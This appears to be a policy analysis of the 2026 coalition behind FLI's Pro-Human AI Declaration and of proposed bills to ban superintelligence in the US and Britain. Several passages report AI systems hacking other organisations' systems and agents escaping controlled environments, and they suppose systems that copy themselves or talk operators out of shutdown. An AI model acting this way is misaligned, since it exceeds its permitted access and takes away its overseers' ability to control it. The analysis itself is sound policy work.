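FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, recruited many of the participants himself. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* who is now a senior fellow at Humans First, told Nguyen (2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*) that Tegmark had invited him to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to the main one in New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't go to New Orleans but helped draft the declaration after months of conversations with Tegmark. She found FLI's views closely matched the guidelines her union had already written for AI in schools. Participants wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin's announcement for FLI, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026).

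About 90 people came to a Marriott hotel for the ratification. FLI had not told them who else was coming, so conservative academics and church leaders learned only when they entered the room that they would be sitting with union officials and the people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. The secrecy probably helped attendance, since nobody could decline the invitation because of another guest. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but the declaration gives the dates as 26–28 January.

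Richardson's *Keep the Future Human* describes the discussions. She works for the G20 Interfaith Forum, whose association signed the declaration. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, opened by contrasting AI as a tool, which might speed up the search for cancer treatments, with a "race to replace" human workers. He warned that superintelligence would absorb power instead of giving it to whoever built it, and he asked for a declaration by the end of the meeting. The participants then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, whether it would erode human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. They compared the largest technology platforms to feudal manor houses and talked about young people harmed by chatbots. In Richardson's account, none of the three discussion questions was about extinction.

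Even the declaration's least popular position had 94% approval among those present. Allen was surprised at how quickly everyone agreed. Such a mixed group was unlikely to agree on everything by chance, so the drafters at the earlier workshops had probably left out whatever was likely to divide the group.

FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that at other conferences the companies' size and money had let their interests take over the discussion. FLI had taken the opposite approach in 2017, when it gathered more than 100 prominent technologists at Asilomar in California to write 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed those principles, and all three now run companies competing to build the most powerful AI.

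Because FLI left the companies out, it could include demands they would have resisted, such as criminal penalties for executives. But for the same reason, the declaration lacks testimony from people who build the systems, which is what made "Pacing the Frontier" persuasive.

### What the 33 principles cover

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), as published, has 33 principles. Hardin reports the same number, but Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports 34.

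| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful systems; independent review before development |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploiting children's emotional attachment; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; people's control over their own data |
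| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Legal liability for defects; criminal penalties for executives in some cases |

The other figure probably comes from a different version of the text. On the Future of Life Institute's page for the New Orleans meeting, a principle on honesty about what AI systems can do appears under both the first and last themes, which brings the total to 34.

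The third principle in the first theme would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. FLI took the wording almost unchanged from its one-demand statement of 2025. A later principle, "No Reckless Architectures", would ban systems that can improve themselves autonomously, copy themselves or resist shutdown, and unlike the superintelligence principle, it sets no condition for lifting the ban. Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" warned that their companies were close to automating AI research, so this ban could affect the industry sooner than the one on superintelligence.

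Roughly six of the 33 principles deal with keeping control of powerful AI. These cover most of what someone who fears extinction would want, but the word "extinction" appears nowhere in the declaration. FLI's preamble warns instead about lost jobs, unaccountable power and damage to childhood, family and faith.

The declaration also omits some popular complaints about AI. It has no principle on copyright, data centres, electricity or water, although environmental harm was the argument that made British participants in Social Change Lab's trial most willing to act. Jobs feature prominently in the preamble, but no principle protects them directly. The closest are that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates and that changes to work need democratic support. Allen recalled that people in New Orleans agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the text mentions only weapons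 of mass destruction.

Signing also commits people to less than the list suggests, because signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. FLI wrote the preamble in its own name. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on the governance of technology, added a note to its signature saying that the parts on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy. A conservative and a socialist can both want prosperity to be "shared broadly" while disagreeing about whether that means lower or higher taxes.

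In February, FLI polled 1,004 likely American voters on the principles. In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until the two conditions are met, and 9% disagreed. This was the lowest support reported for any principle, but the highest was only 85%, so adding the prohibition did not make the list much less popular. The poll is weaker evidence of what voters would choose if they had to give something up, because its headline result, 80% to 10%, came from asking people to choose between a future in which humans stay in charge and children are protected, and one in which AI moves fast and avoids heavy rules.

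### Who signed, and in what capacity

Nguyen had never seen a broader range of signatories on one political document. The unions that signed include Weingarten's and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors. The religious signatories include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Bannon, Glenn Beck and the Institute for Family Studies signed from the right, and Ralph Nader, Public Citizen and the Progressive Democrats of America from the left. FLI also persuaded the Center for AI and Digital Policy to sign. One of that group's leaders, Merve Hickok, had complained that funding for rival camps was polarising the debate about AI.

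FLI first told journalists that the AFL-CIO, a large federation of American unions, had signed the declaration, when only its Tech Institute had. The difference matters to a legislator who wants to know how many voters a signatory represents. The list of organisations that endorsed the text has more than 200 entries, including duplicates, a travel agency and a maker of guitar pickups. The biographies FLI put online for the New Orleans meeting included staff from the ACLU and the Heritage Foundation, leading organisations on the left and right, but neither organisation is on the list.

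Most of the AI-risk organisations took part in some way. ControlAI, PauseAI, Encode and Humans First signed as organisations. At MIRI and CAIS, individual staff signed, including MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon. ControlAI and PauseAI both prefer focused messaging, but they could sign without contradicting themselves. Signing FLI's text takes an afternoon at most and leaves ControlAI free to keep briefing politicians only about extinction. Bourgon's signature is also consistent with MIRI's argument against adding other issues to a demand, since MIRI's objection is to making agreement on those issues a condition of working together on superintelligence.

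### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom on 15 September 2026. Nearly 300 people attended, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The timing was fortunate. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown the weekend before, and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic over the dangers of AI, was due to appear, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The speakers included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

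Sanders spoke first and Bannon followed. Ben Cumming of FLI had told The Philadelphia Inquirer in April that people as different as these two were "fighting for the same thing". They agreed that AI was dangerous and that AI companies couldn't be trusted to police themselves, but they proposed very different remedies.

Sanders announced a bill with the Texas Democrat Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause advanced AI development until scientists had drawn up safety rules. He also wanted binding international rules, and told NPR he hoped Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met the following week.

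Bannon wanted to press Trump to act on his own, without legislation. Scripps News quoted him as saying that "this has to be executive action". He had talked elsewhere of "quarantining" China while the United States wrote its own rules. On stage he called for curbs on sharing chips and knowledge with China, and for sending home every Chinese national in American AI laboratories.

These plans would conflict. A treaty depends on China accepting limits and on each side being able to verify the other's compliance, which will be much harder if the United States has just expelled Chinese researchers. Bannon's route would be quicker than a law or a treaty, but the next president could undo it in a day. For anyone who mainly fears a race to superintelligence between Chinese and American laboratories, the choice between the two plans matters more than anything Sanders and Bannon agree on.

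The declaration says that superintelligence should be prohibited but not who should prohibit it, by what kind of law, or in which countries. It doesn't mention China or treaties. One of its principles says that major changes to work and society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree", which is in tension with Bannon's preference for executive action. Sanders also departs from the text, because he wants a permanent ban and the declaration's would end when scientists and the public are satisfied. If FLI had tried to settle these points in New Orleans, it would almost certainly have lost some signers.

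Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America and attended the New Orleans meeting, had told Nguyen that he couldn't foresee political opposition to the declaration from left or right. That was plausible while the declaration was only a set of principles. By the time of the assembly, politicians were debating an actual slowdown, which had powerful opponents. The day before the assembly, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. But Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*. She may have been responding to the companies' warnings as much as to FLI's event.

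### Whether varied supporters help a bill in Congress

Weingarten told Nguyen why she joined people she usually opposes. She said her union could push for child safety on its own, but legislators would feel much more pressure if other unions, religious organisations and some conservatives asked for the same thing.

The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz tested a similar idea in *Prioritized Interests*, a 2020 article in the *Journal of Politics*. Congressional committees have time for only a few of the thousands of bills that members introduce. Lorenz argued that committees prefer bills that can survive the later stages, and that a bill is more likely to do so if it has support from interests that seldom agree, such as a union and an employers' association. He collected the positions that organised groups had taken on several thousand bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, measured how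 varied each bill's supporters were, and checked whether a committee had considered the bill.

Bills with more varied supporters were more likely to receive committee attention. Neither the number of supporters nor their campaign donations showed the same association. This is a reason for AI-risk organisations to recruit one evangelical association rather than ten more groups like themselves. The finding on donations is also encouraging for a field that will never match the AI industry's election spending.

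However, Lorenz did not assign supporters to bills at random, so some groups may have joined a bill because they could already see it was going to move. Committee attention is also only an early step, and most bills that get it don't become law. Finally, he studied support for particular bills, so a coalition behind a list of principles gets no benefit until its members endorse the same bill. If the teachers' union backs a law on chatbots and children while ControlAI backs one on superintelligence, each bill has a narrow set of supporters, even though both organisations have signed the declaration.

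### The case for allying with people who are already angry

Humans First has made the most determined attempt to turn a broad coalition into a movement. Alex McCoy, its head of left coalition, works with progressives, while Allen is well known to Bannon's audience. The group holds small meetings where people from both sides talk about AI. NBC News reported that the organiser Jeremy Ornstein opened the New York meeting by saying that AI was "not a problem of the future" but a source of power now, which billionaires and tyrants would both try to claim. The group's demand that politicians refuse AI companies' money follows from this view, and people can support it without agreeing about what AI will eventually do.

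McCoy defends the strategy in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He thinks that arguments about AI safety will never outweigh the industry's money and influence unless the people making them ally with organised groups of voters. He expects Congress to pass AI legislation eventually, and thinks that whoever has organised by then will decide what it contains. He also expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because people fight hardest over what is already happening to them. He calls these issues symptoms of an underlying problem, which is that nobody can hold a small set of investors and executives to account, and he believes that people who fear extinction are describing the same problem in a different way.

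John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He worked in television and video until a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky convinced him that AI might kill everyone. Extinction is still his main concern, but he thinks campaigners have to approach it by "side roads", meaning people's other worries about AI. Transformer gives the example of an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a data centre is going up behind the local school, and nobody knows what his teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman wants AI-safety advocates to work on all of these worries and to recruit ordinary people who will talk to their neighbours. Some people in the field don't want him as its spokesman, and CAIS parted ways with him over remarks about burning down AI laboratories.

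This view has some support inside the field. Transformer cites a survey in which 17 prominent AI-safety experts named the community's biggest mistakes, mainly that it was too insular and argued too theoretically. Like McCoy, the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes fear of concentrated power as common ground, and it advises campaigners to look for allies in town halls, unions and churches.

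### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued against building an AI safety movement before FLI's coalition existed. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, he wrote that safety advocates wanted a movement because they faced political hostility, had won few recent victories and saw no obvious path to more. He compared them to people summoning spirits they cannot control. That May, in another essay for his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, he had warned that obvious political opportunism could hurt AI policy in both parties.

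Leicht told Transformer he worried that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will stop campaigning on extinction risk. If 100,000 people join because of their electricity bills, the leaders will have to answer to them, and when a senator offers cheaper electricity but nothing on superintelligence, most members will want to accept. His other main worry was that popular causes, such as moratoriums on data centres, may not make good policy.

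His second worry is that a badly run movement could ruin what he thinks are the field's best assets, the standing of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* describes one way this could happen, using the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid on course for Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances. She may be right about zoning, but people will start to doubt her warning about the asteroid. The essay argues that a researcher who warns of extinction and then campaigns about chatbot addiction similarly makes the extinction warning sound like ordinary politics.

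Leicht admits that the present approach has a serious weakness, and he has no solution to it. A small community thinks it understands what is coming, while most people know very little about it. McCoy calls Leicht's position "anti-politics". McCoy has a point, because advocates have been able to draw on expert credibility since 2023, and it has not yet produced a law that would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

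### What the coalition's record says about both

The declaration is some evidence against Leicht's first worry. FLI negotiated with unions, churches and partisans of both sides, and the prohibition of superintelligence stayed in almost word for word. At the coalition's largest event, the most prominent left-wing speaker announced a ban on superintelligence rather than a law about jobs.

However, Sanders may not owe that position to the coalition. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares met him at MIRI's offices in February, before FLI published the declaration. The two specialists may have persuaded him of the danger in the way ControlAI persuades British MPs. FLI later gave him a platform alongside someone he would not usually appear with. In that case, the coalition helped to publicise a demand that focused messaging had produced.

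Congress's response fits Leicht's prediction better. In the week of the assembly, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from higher electricity costs near data centres. NPR described it as a nod to voters' anger about AI. Its supporters could tell those voters they had acted on AI, even though the bill wouldn't slow any company's research. FLI's coalition didn't cause this, since the declaration never mentions data centres, and McCoy could answer that the House was doing what organised voters had asked for, as he says it always will. But he still needs to explain how anger about electricity turns into support for a ban on superintelligence when Congress can satisfy that anger by doing much less.

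The assembly also illustrates the risk to credibility. Bannon told the audience that AI companies calling for safety rules were using a crisis to build "a moat, a cartel". AI-risk organisations depend heavily on warnings from people inside those companies, and some politicians already suspect that these warnings are a sales tactic. FLI gave a famous speaker the chance to spread that suspicion three days after company leaders had begun to ask for a slower pace. Bannon also stressed that "we're not doomers", which separates him from the people whose evidence he needs for his argument. But he reached conservatives who would never listen to Yudkowsky, so FLI may reasonably think his appearance was worth the risk.

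McCoy's claim that talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest is harder to judge. In his favour, Transformer counted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people at a San Francisco march in March 2026 that was mostly about the race to superintelligence. But PauseAI UK brought out hundreds in November with placards about extinction, though only after a summer of alarming news. Neither crowd was close to the size a large union could organise, but the declaration doesn't oblige the unions that signed it to organise anything.

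Another Transformer article, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, noted that striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence had little connecting them. FLI has since got the actors' union and the researchers to sign the same declaration, which is more than many sceptics expected. But Congress has not yet tested the coalition by offering only some signatories what they want. Whistleblower groups refused a trade of that kind during the fight over pre-emption. A strong law on children and chatbots that left out superintelligence would be a similar test for the declaration's signatories. The teachers' union and the Institute for Family Studies would have good reason to accept it, and nothing in the declaration calls on them to hold out for the rest.

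## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence

The Pro-Human AI Declaration called for a prohibition of superintelligence but left open who should enact it and how. In September 2026, politicians in Washington and London proposed laws to impose one. Senator Bernie Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and published its text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Several AI-risk organisations had wanted such a law for years, but this bill came from a single wing of one party.

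### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The bill defines superintelligence partly by comparison with humans and partly by the damage a system could do. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Present-day chatbots arguably already match most people at a broad range of tasks, so the first wording might cover them. In both versions, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

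The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause work on less powerful but still advanced AI, which the House version generally defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

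PauseAI's 2024 proposal used the same figure of 10^25, but its pause would last until developers knew how to build such systems safely. The bill's pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had issued the required safety rules, even if developers still didn't know how. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by appointing officials to write weak rules, but would prolong it by refusing to staff the department.

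The department would have Cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Officials would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

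People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", in which the government forces them to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

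The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls. When asked how a US law could deal with a global threat, in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar said that rules at home would show other countries that America was serious about a deal. He added that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so strict American rules would slow them down too. That may be true for a while, but Chinese companies could still continue their own research without American models to learn from. MIRI's draft agreement avoids this problem by binding many states at once, although all of them would have to sign.

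The sponsors based much of their case on promises the AI companies had made. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic saying they would stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. It also lists the summer's incidents, in which AI from all three companies hacked into other organisations' systems, and claims that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That claim is a little unfair to OpenAI, since Sam Altman had said in July that the Hugging Face breach forced it to pause training. But the argument is a clever one to make to politicians who hesitate to overrule an industry, because it presents the pause as something the industry had already promised.

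### Banning the steps that lead to superintelligence

A developer may not discover that a system exceeds human abilities until after training it, when a ban would come too late. To address this, Sanders and Casar's bill would also ban AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, even if a company used it only internally.

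Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Employees of the AI companies warned about the same danger in "Pacing the Frontier". But the libertarian magazine Reason points out in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. Reason also notes that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits, so it would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have.

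Reason opposes the bill, but its reading of the text is hard to dispute. Casar was right that the bill would not pause all AI, since a program that reads X-rays would have none of the six traits. But the bill is much more likely to ban the most widely used chatbots. Some supporters may see this as its main strength because they think current systems are already too risky. Politicians who thought the bill would ban only future systems might object to this.

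Rewording the bill would only partly solve this problem. A law that forbids the early steps towards superintelligence will also ban some existing products, while one that applies only to unmistakable cases may take effect too late. An AI-risk organisation that endorses the bill should therefore be ready to explain which current systems it wants companies to switch off. It will also have to answer Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, who called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). A ban on superintelligence alone would leave many of those benefits intact, but a ban on all six traits is harder to defend on those grounds.

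### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had worked with ControlAI on an amendment for emergency shutdowns, unveiled his own bill in the week of 8 September. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as "a system that could disempower state authorities", according to Common Dreams.

This definition leaves out any comparison with human intelligence, so regulators would have to judge whether a system could take power from the state. They would not have to decide whether it was better than people at most tasks, which is difficult when it is brilliant at mathematics and poor at running a shop. A narrow system that was extremely good at hacking might meet the definition, while a brilliant but harmless scientific assistant might not. Officials would still have to predict what a system could do before it did it, so the question of timing remains. Sobel's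 definition describes the danger in terms of national security, like the statement that Sobel had signed for ControlAI.

Sobel belongs to the governing party, but ministers rejected a ban on superintelligence the same month. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law against the government's wishes. Sobel has an advantage over Sanders because ControlAI's supporters already come from several parties, so British campaigners can present a ban as a cross-party demand.

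### Who has supported the American bill

The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors without supporting their bill. Roll Call reported that its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, gave Sanders and Casar credit for confronting the danger but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, in an article in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, he had urged Presidents Trump and Xi to make an enforceable and verifiable deal on AI. Readers of that article might have stopped listening to him if he had then endorsed a bill by Sanders. But opponents can now say that even a group worried about superintelligence thinks the bill goes too far.

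ControlAI was more involved in the bill, having advised on it, but a group can advise on a bill without endorsing it. Sanders's earlier meeting with MIRI and his speech at FLI's assembly were not endorsements of his bill either.

The bill matches the organisations' existing demands to very different degrees.

| Organisation | What it already wanted | How the bill compares |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | National laws against developing superintelligence | Contains such a ban, and adds a pause and a government department |
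| PauseAI | A pause by treaty until advanced AI is safe | Pauses American development first, until a department has made rules |
| MIRI | An international agreement to prohibit superintelligence | Bans it in one country and tells the government to seek agreements |
| FLI | A prohibition until scientists and the public agree to lift it | Makes the ban permanent |
| CAIS Action Fund | American leadership in AI and protection from security threats | Addresses the threats, but stops American companies before foreign ones |
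| Encode | Achievable safety laws, such as SB 53 | Goes much further than any law Encode has helped to pass |

ControlAI's position is closest to the bill, but endorsing it would also mean endorsing a new Cabinet department that ControlAI's main demand does not require. The CAIS Action Fund would find it hard to reconcile an endorsement with its message about keeping America ahead.

The most unexpected supporters work at AI companies. The Associated Press reported that several current employees had endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said in a personal capacity that the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe. Their support is good evidence that their fear is sincere,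 since the bill could shut down much of their employers' work. Many who signed the far milder "Pacing the Frontier" would surely refuse to endorse this bill.

Support also came from outside the AI-risk field. *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, asks people to tell their representatives to pass the bill. It warns that top AI scientists see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and it does not mention water or electricity, even though environmental harm was the argument that worked best in Social Change Lab's trial. Food & Water Watch adopted the extinction message without weakening it. However, the petition appeared on a page run by the left-wing website Daily Kos, so it probably reached people who already liked Sanders.

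### Whether to endorse a bill from one wing of one party

A group that wants a ban has good reasons to endorse the first serious attempt at one. ITIF attacked the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Other politicians will be slower to follow them if opponents attack the sponsors of a ban and the groups that asked for it don't support them. Supporters can also ask for changes. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and they are more likely to rewrite the definition of a precursor for an ally than for a critic.

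The main drawback is that the bill has become part of the Democrats' plans. Its sponsors said it should be a top priority if the party won Congress. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that they also saw it as a priority for the party's potential presidential candidates. Some of those candidates had already begun to compete over AI. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate it the day before Sanders released his text, and Gavin Newsom had signed an executive order the week before, according to the Associated Press. The sponsors also promised to stop "AI oligarchs", which is familiar language on the left. A Republican who sees an AI-risk organisation's logo beside that phrase may assume that the organisation is aligned with the Democrats.

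AI-risk organisations need Republican votes. In the new Senate, the Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the Senate, so 11 Republicans would have to join them even if every Democrat agreed. A formal treaty needs the same two-thirds majority and a president willing to negotiate it.

Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, apparently unaware that the word already had a narrower meaning. A staff member who has adopted the new vocabulary could take "ban superintelligence" to mean "ban AI", so groups that use the word when lobbying Republican offices will now have to explain it first.

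The idea of a ban is less partisan than this bill. Casar cited a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban and about 25% opposed it, so the supporters must include many people who don't vote for Democrats. FLI's February poll found similar support for a prohibition that could end later. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) described Democrats as generally favouring heavier rules but both parties as internally divided.

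This could change if voters come to see the issue as partisan. Concern about AI's environmental effects may already be moving that way. In a poll the Associated Press helped run, the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about these effects rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase. Concern about superintelligence might not become partisan too, but a group that hopes for Republican votes has reason to be careful.

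A group could reduce this drawback by endorsing only the prohibition. It could thank Sanders and Casar for proposing a ban, take no position on the department or the dissolution of companies, and promise equal support to any Republican who introduces a similar clause. Opponents may ignore the distinction, as RedState did when it used ControlAI's advice as grounds for calling the whole bill a British import. But the group could give a clear and honest answer to a Republican legislator who asked about its position.

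The right choice also depends on whom a group needs to persuade. An organisation that mobilises voters may gain members by backing Sanders, who can reach far more people than it can. One that depends on meetings with Republican staff has more to lose, and its endorsement would help the bill less than it might think, since legislators already expect AI-risk organisations to support a ban. Lorenz's research suggests the bill would benefit more from supporters who seldom agree with progressives. AI-risk organisations could therefore help most by persuading a conservative signatory of the Pro-Human AI Declaration to support a ban in its own name.

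### Narrower bills with sponsors from both parties

Several other bills would do less but already have support from Democrats and Republicans. Most of the descriptions below come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, and that of Josh Hawley's bill from Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (Republican), with one cosponsor from each party | Set up a federal programme to assess advanced AI, including work towards superintelligence |
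| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers of advanced AI keep a way to suspend it or shut it down |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and let the government suspend development when catastrophe is imminent |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (September 2026) | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |

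The AI Kill Switch Act is the easiest of these to combine with a ban. Requiring companies to be able to turn off their systems doesn't permit them to build superintelligence, so a group can support both without contradicting itself. Lieu is also a natural ally, because he was one of the first sitting legislators to sign a statement about extinction from AI.

MIRI and ControlAI would still think the act far too weak on its own. An off-switch works only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out in July, according to Sanders's office. A system much more capable than its operators might also copy itself elsewhere or persuade them not to press the switch. The act could even do harm if legislators who voted for it felt they had dealt with the problem. A group that supports both measures can reduce this risk by telling every legislator's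 office that the switch is for present systems and that superintelligence needs a separate ban.

Supporting both the ban and the FRONTIER Act with the same enthusiasm would be harder. The FRONTIER Act would let a company continue if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, whereas the ban makes no such exception. A group could still prefer the FRONTIER Act to no law. The Stop Rogue AI Act raises no such conflict because its guidelines would be voluntary, as Common Dreams noted when it compared the two proposals. Supporting it therefore has few drawbacks, though it also achieves little.

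These bills give AI-risk organisations something to discuss with Republicans who would never co-sponsor a bill with Sanders. Hawley's is especially useful because it comes from a conservative and describes much the same danger as Sanders's bill did a year later, namely systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains and may modify themselves to escape human control. Hawley proposed evaluating such systems rather than banning them. In early September 2026, ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments, which suggests that the summer's events had alarmed more than just progressives.

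### After the midterm elections

After the Democrats' victory in November, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original sponsors, called for a pause, regulation and a ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1". By then, the Senate bill was still with the Commerce Committee and the House bill with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

The election gave the sponsors more power but no clear instruction from voters to ban superintelligence. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. Voters worried mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. They could reject a data centre for those reasons without having any opinion about AI research, so presenting the 33 results as support for a ban would overstate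 them.

Backing candidates would have tied AI-risk organisations to a party even more closely than backing the bill, which could lose its party label if new sponsors joined. Candidates also hold positions on unrelated issues such as taxes, abortion and immigration. Tax law gives ControlAI's American entity more freedom than a charity to back candidates, but a group that helped defeat a Republican in November would find it awkward to ask that politician's colleagues for a meeting in January. The super PACs on both sides had much more money to spend on elections and fewer relationships to protect.

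Casar has since looked for a proposal that could attract Republicans. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). According to *Reason*, he later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI alone should be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Such a bill could leave out the Cabinet department and most of the other provisions that an AI-risk organisation would have to defend on Sanders's behalf, but still address the process that many of these groups expect to lead to superintelligence.

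Deciding what to forbid would be difficult. A day before Casar's post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If Congress banned AI that "greatly" speeds up AI research, companies and regulators could spend years arguing about whether a doubling qualified. A company could avoid a ban that covered only research with no human involvement by having one employee approve each step. When asked on the podcast how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which does not define recursive self-improvement.

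## Keeping distance from militant groups and from violence

AI-risk organisations that hesitate to endorse Sanders's bill worry that Republicans will take them for Democrats. PauseAI has had the more dangerous problem of being associated with lawbreaking and violence. Since November 2025, journalists and critics have repeatedly discussed it alongside Stop AI, whose members break the law when they protest, and alongside people suspected of threatening or attacking OpenAI staff.

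### Why PauseAI and Stop AI separated

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore of PauseAI US as saying of them, "I kicked them out". The pair wanted to use civil disobedience (openly breaking the law in protest), but PauseAI allows only legal protests. Stop AI also wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence rather than a pause, but Elmore attributes the split to tactics.

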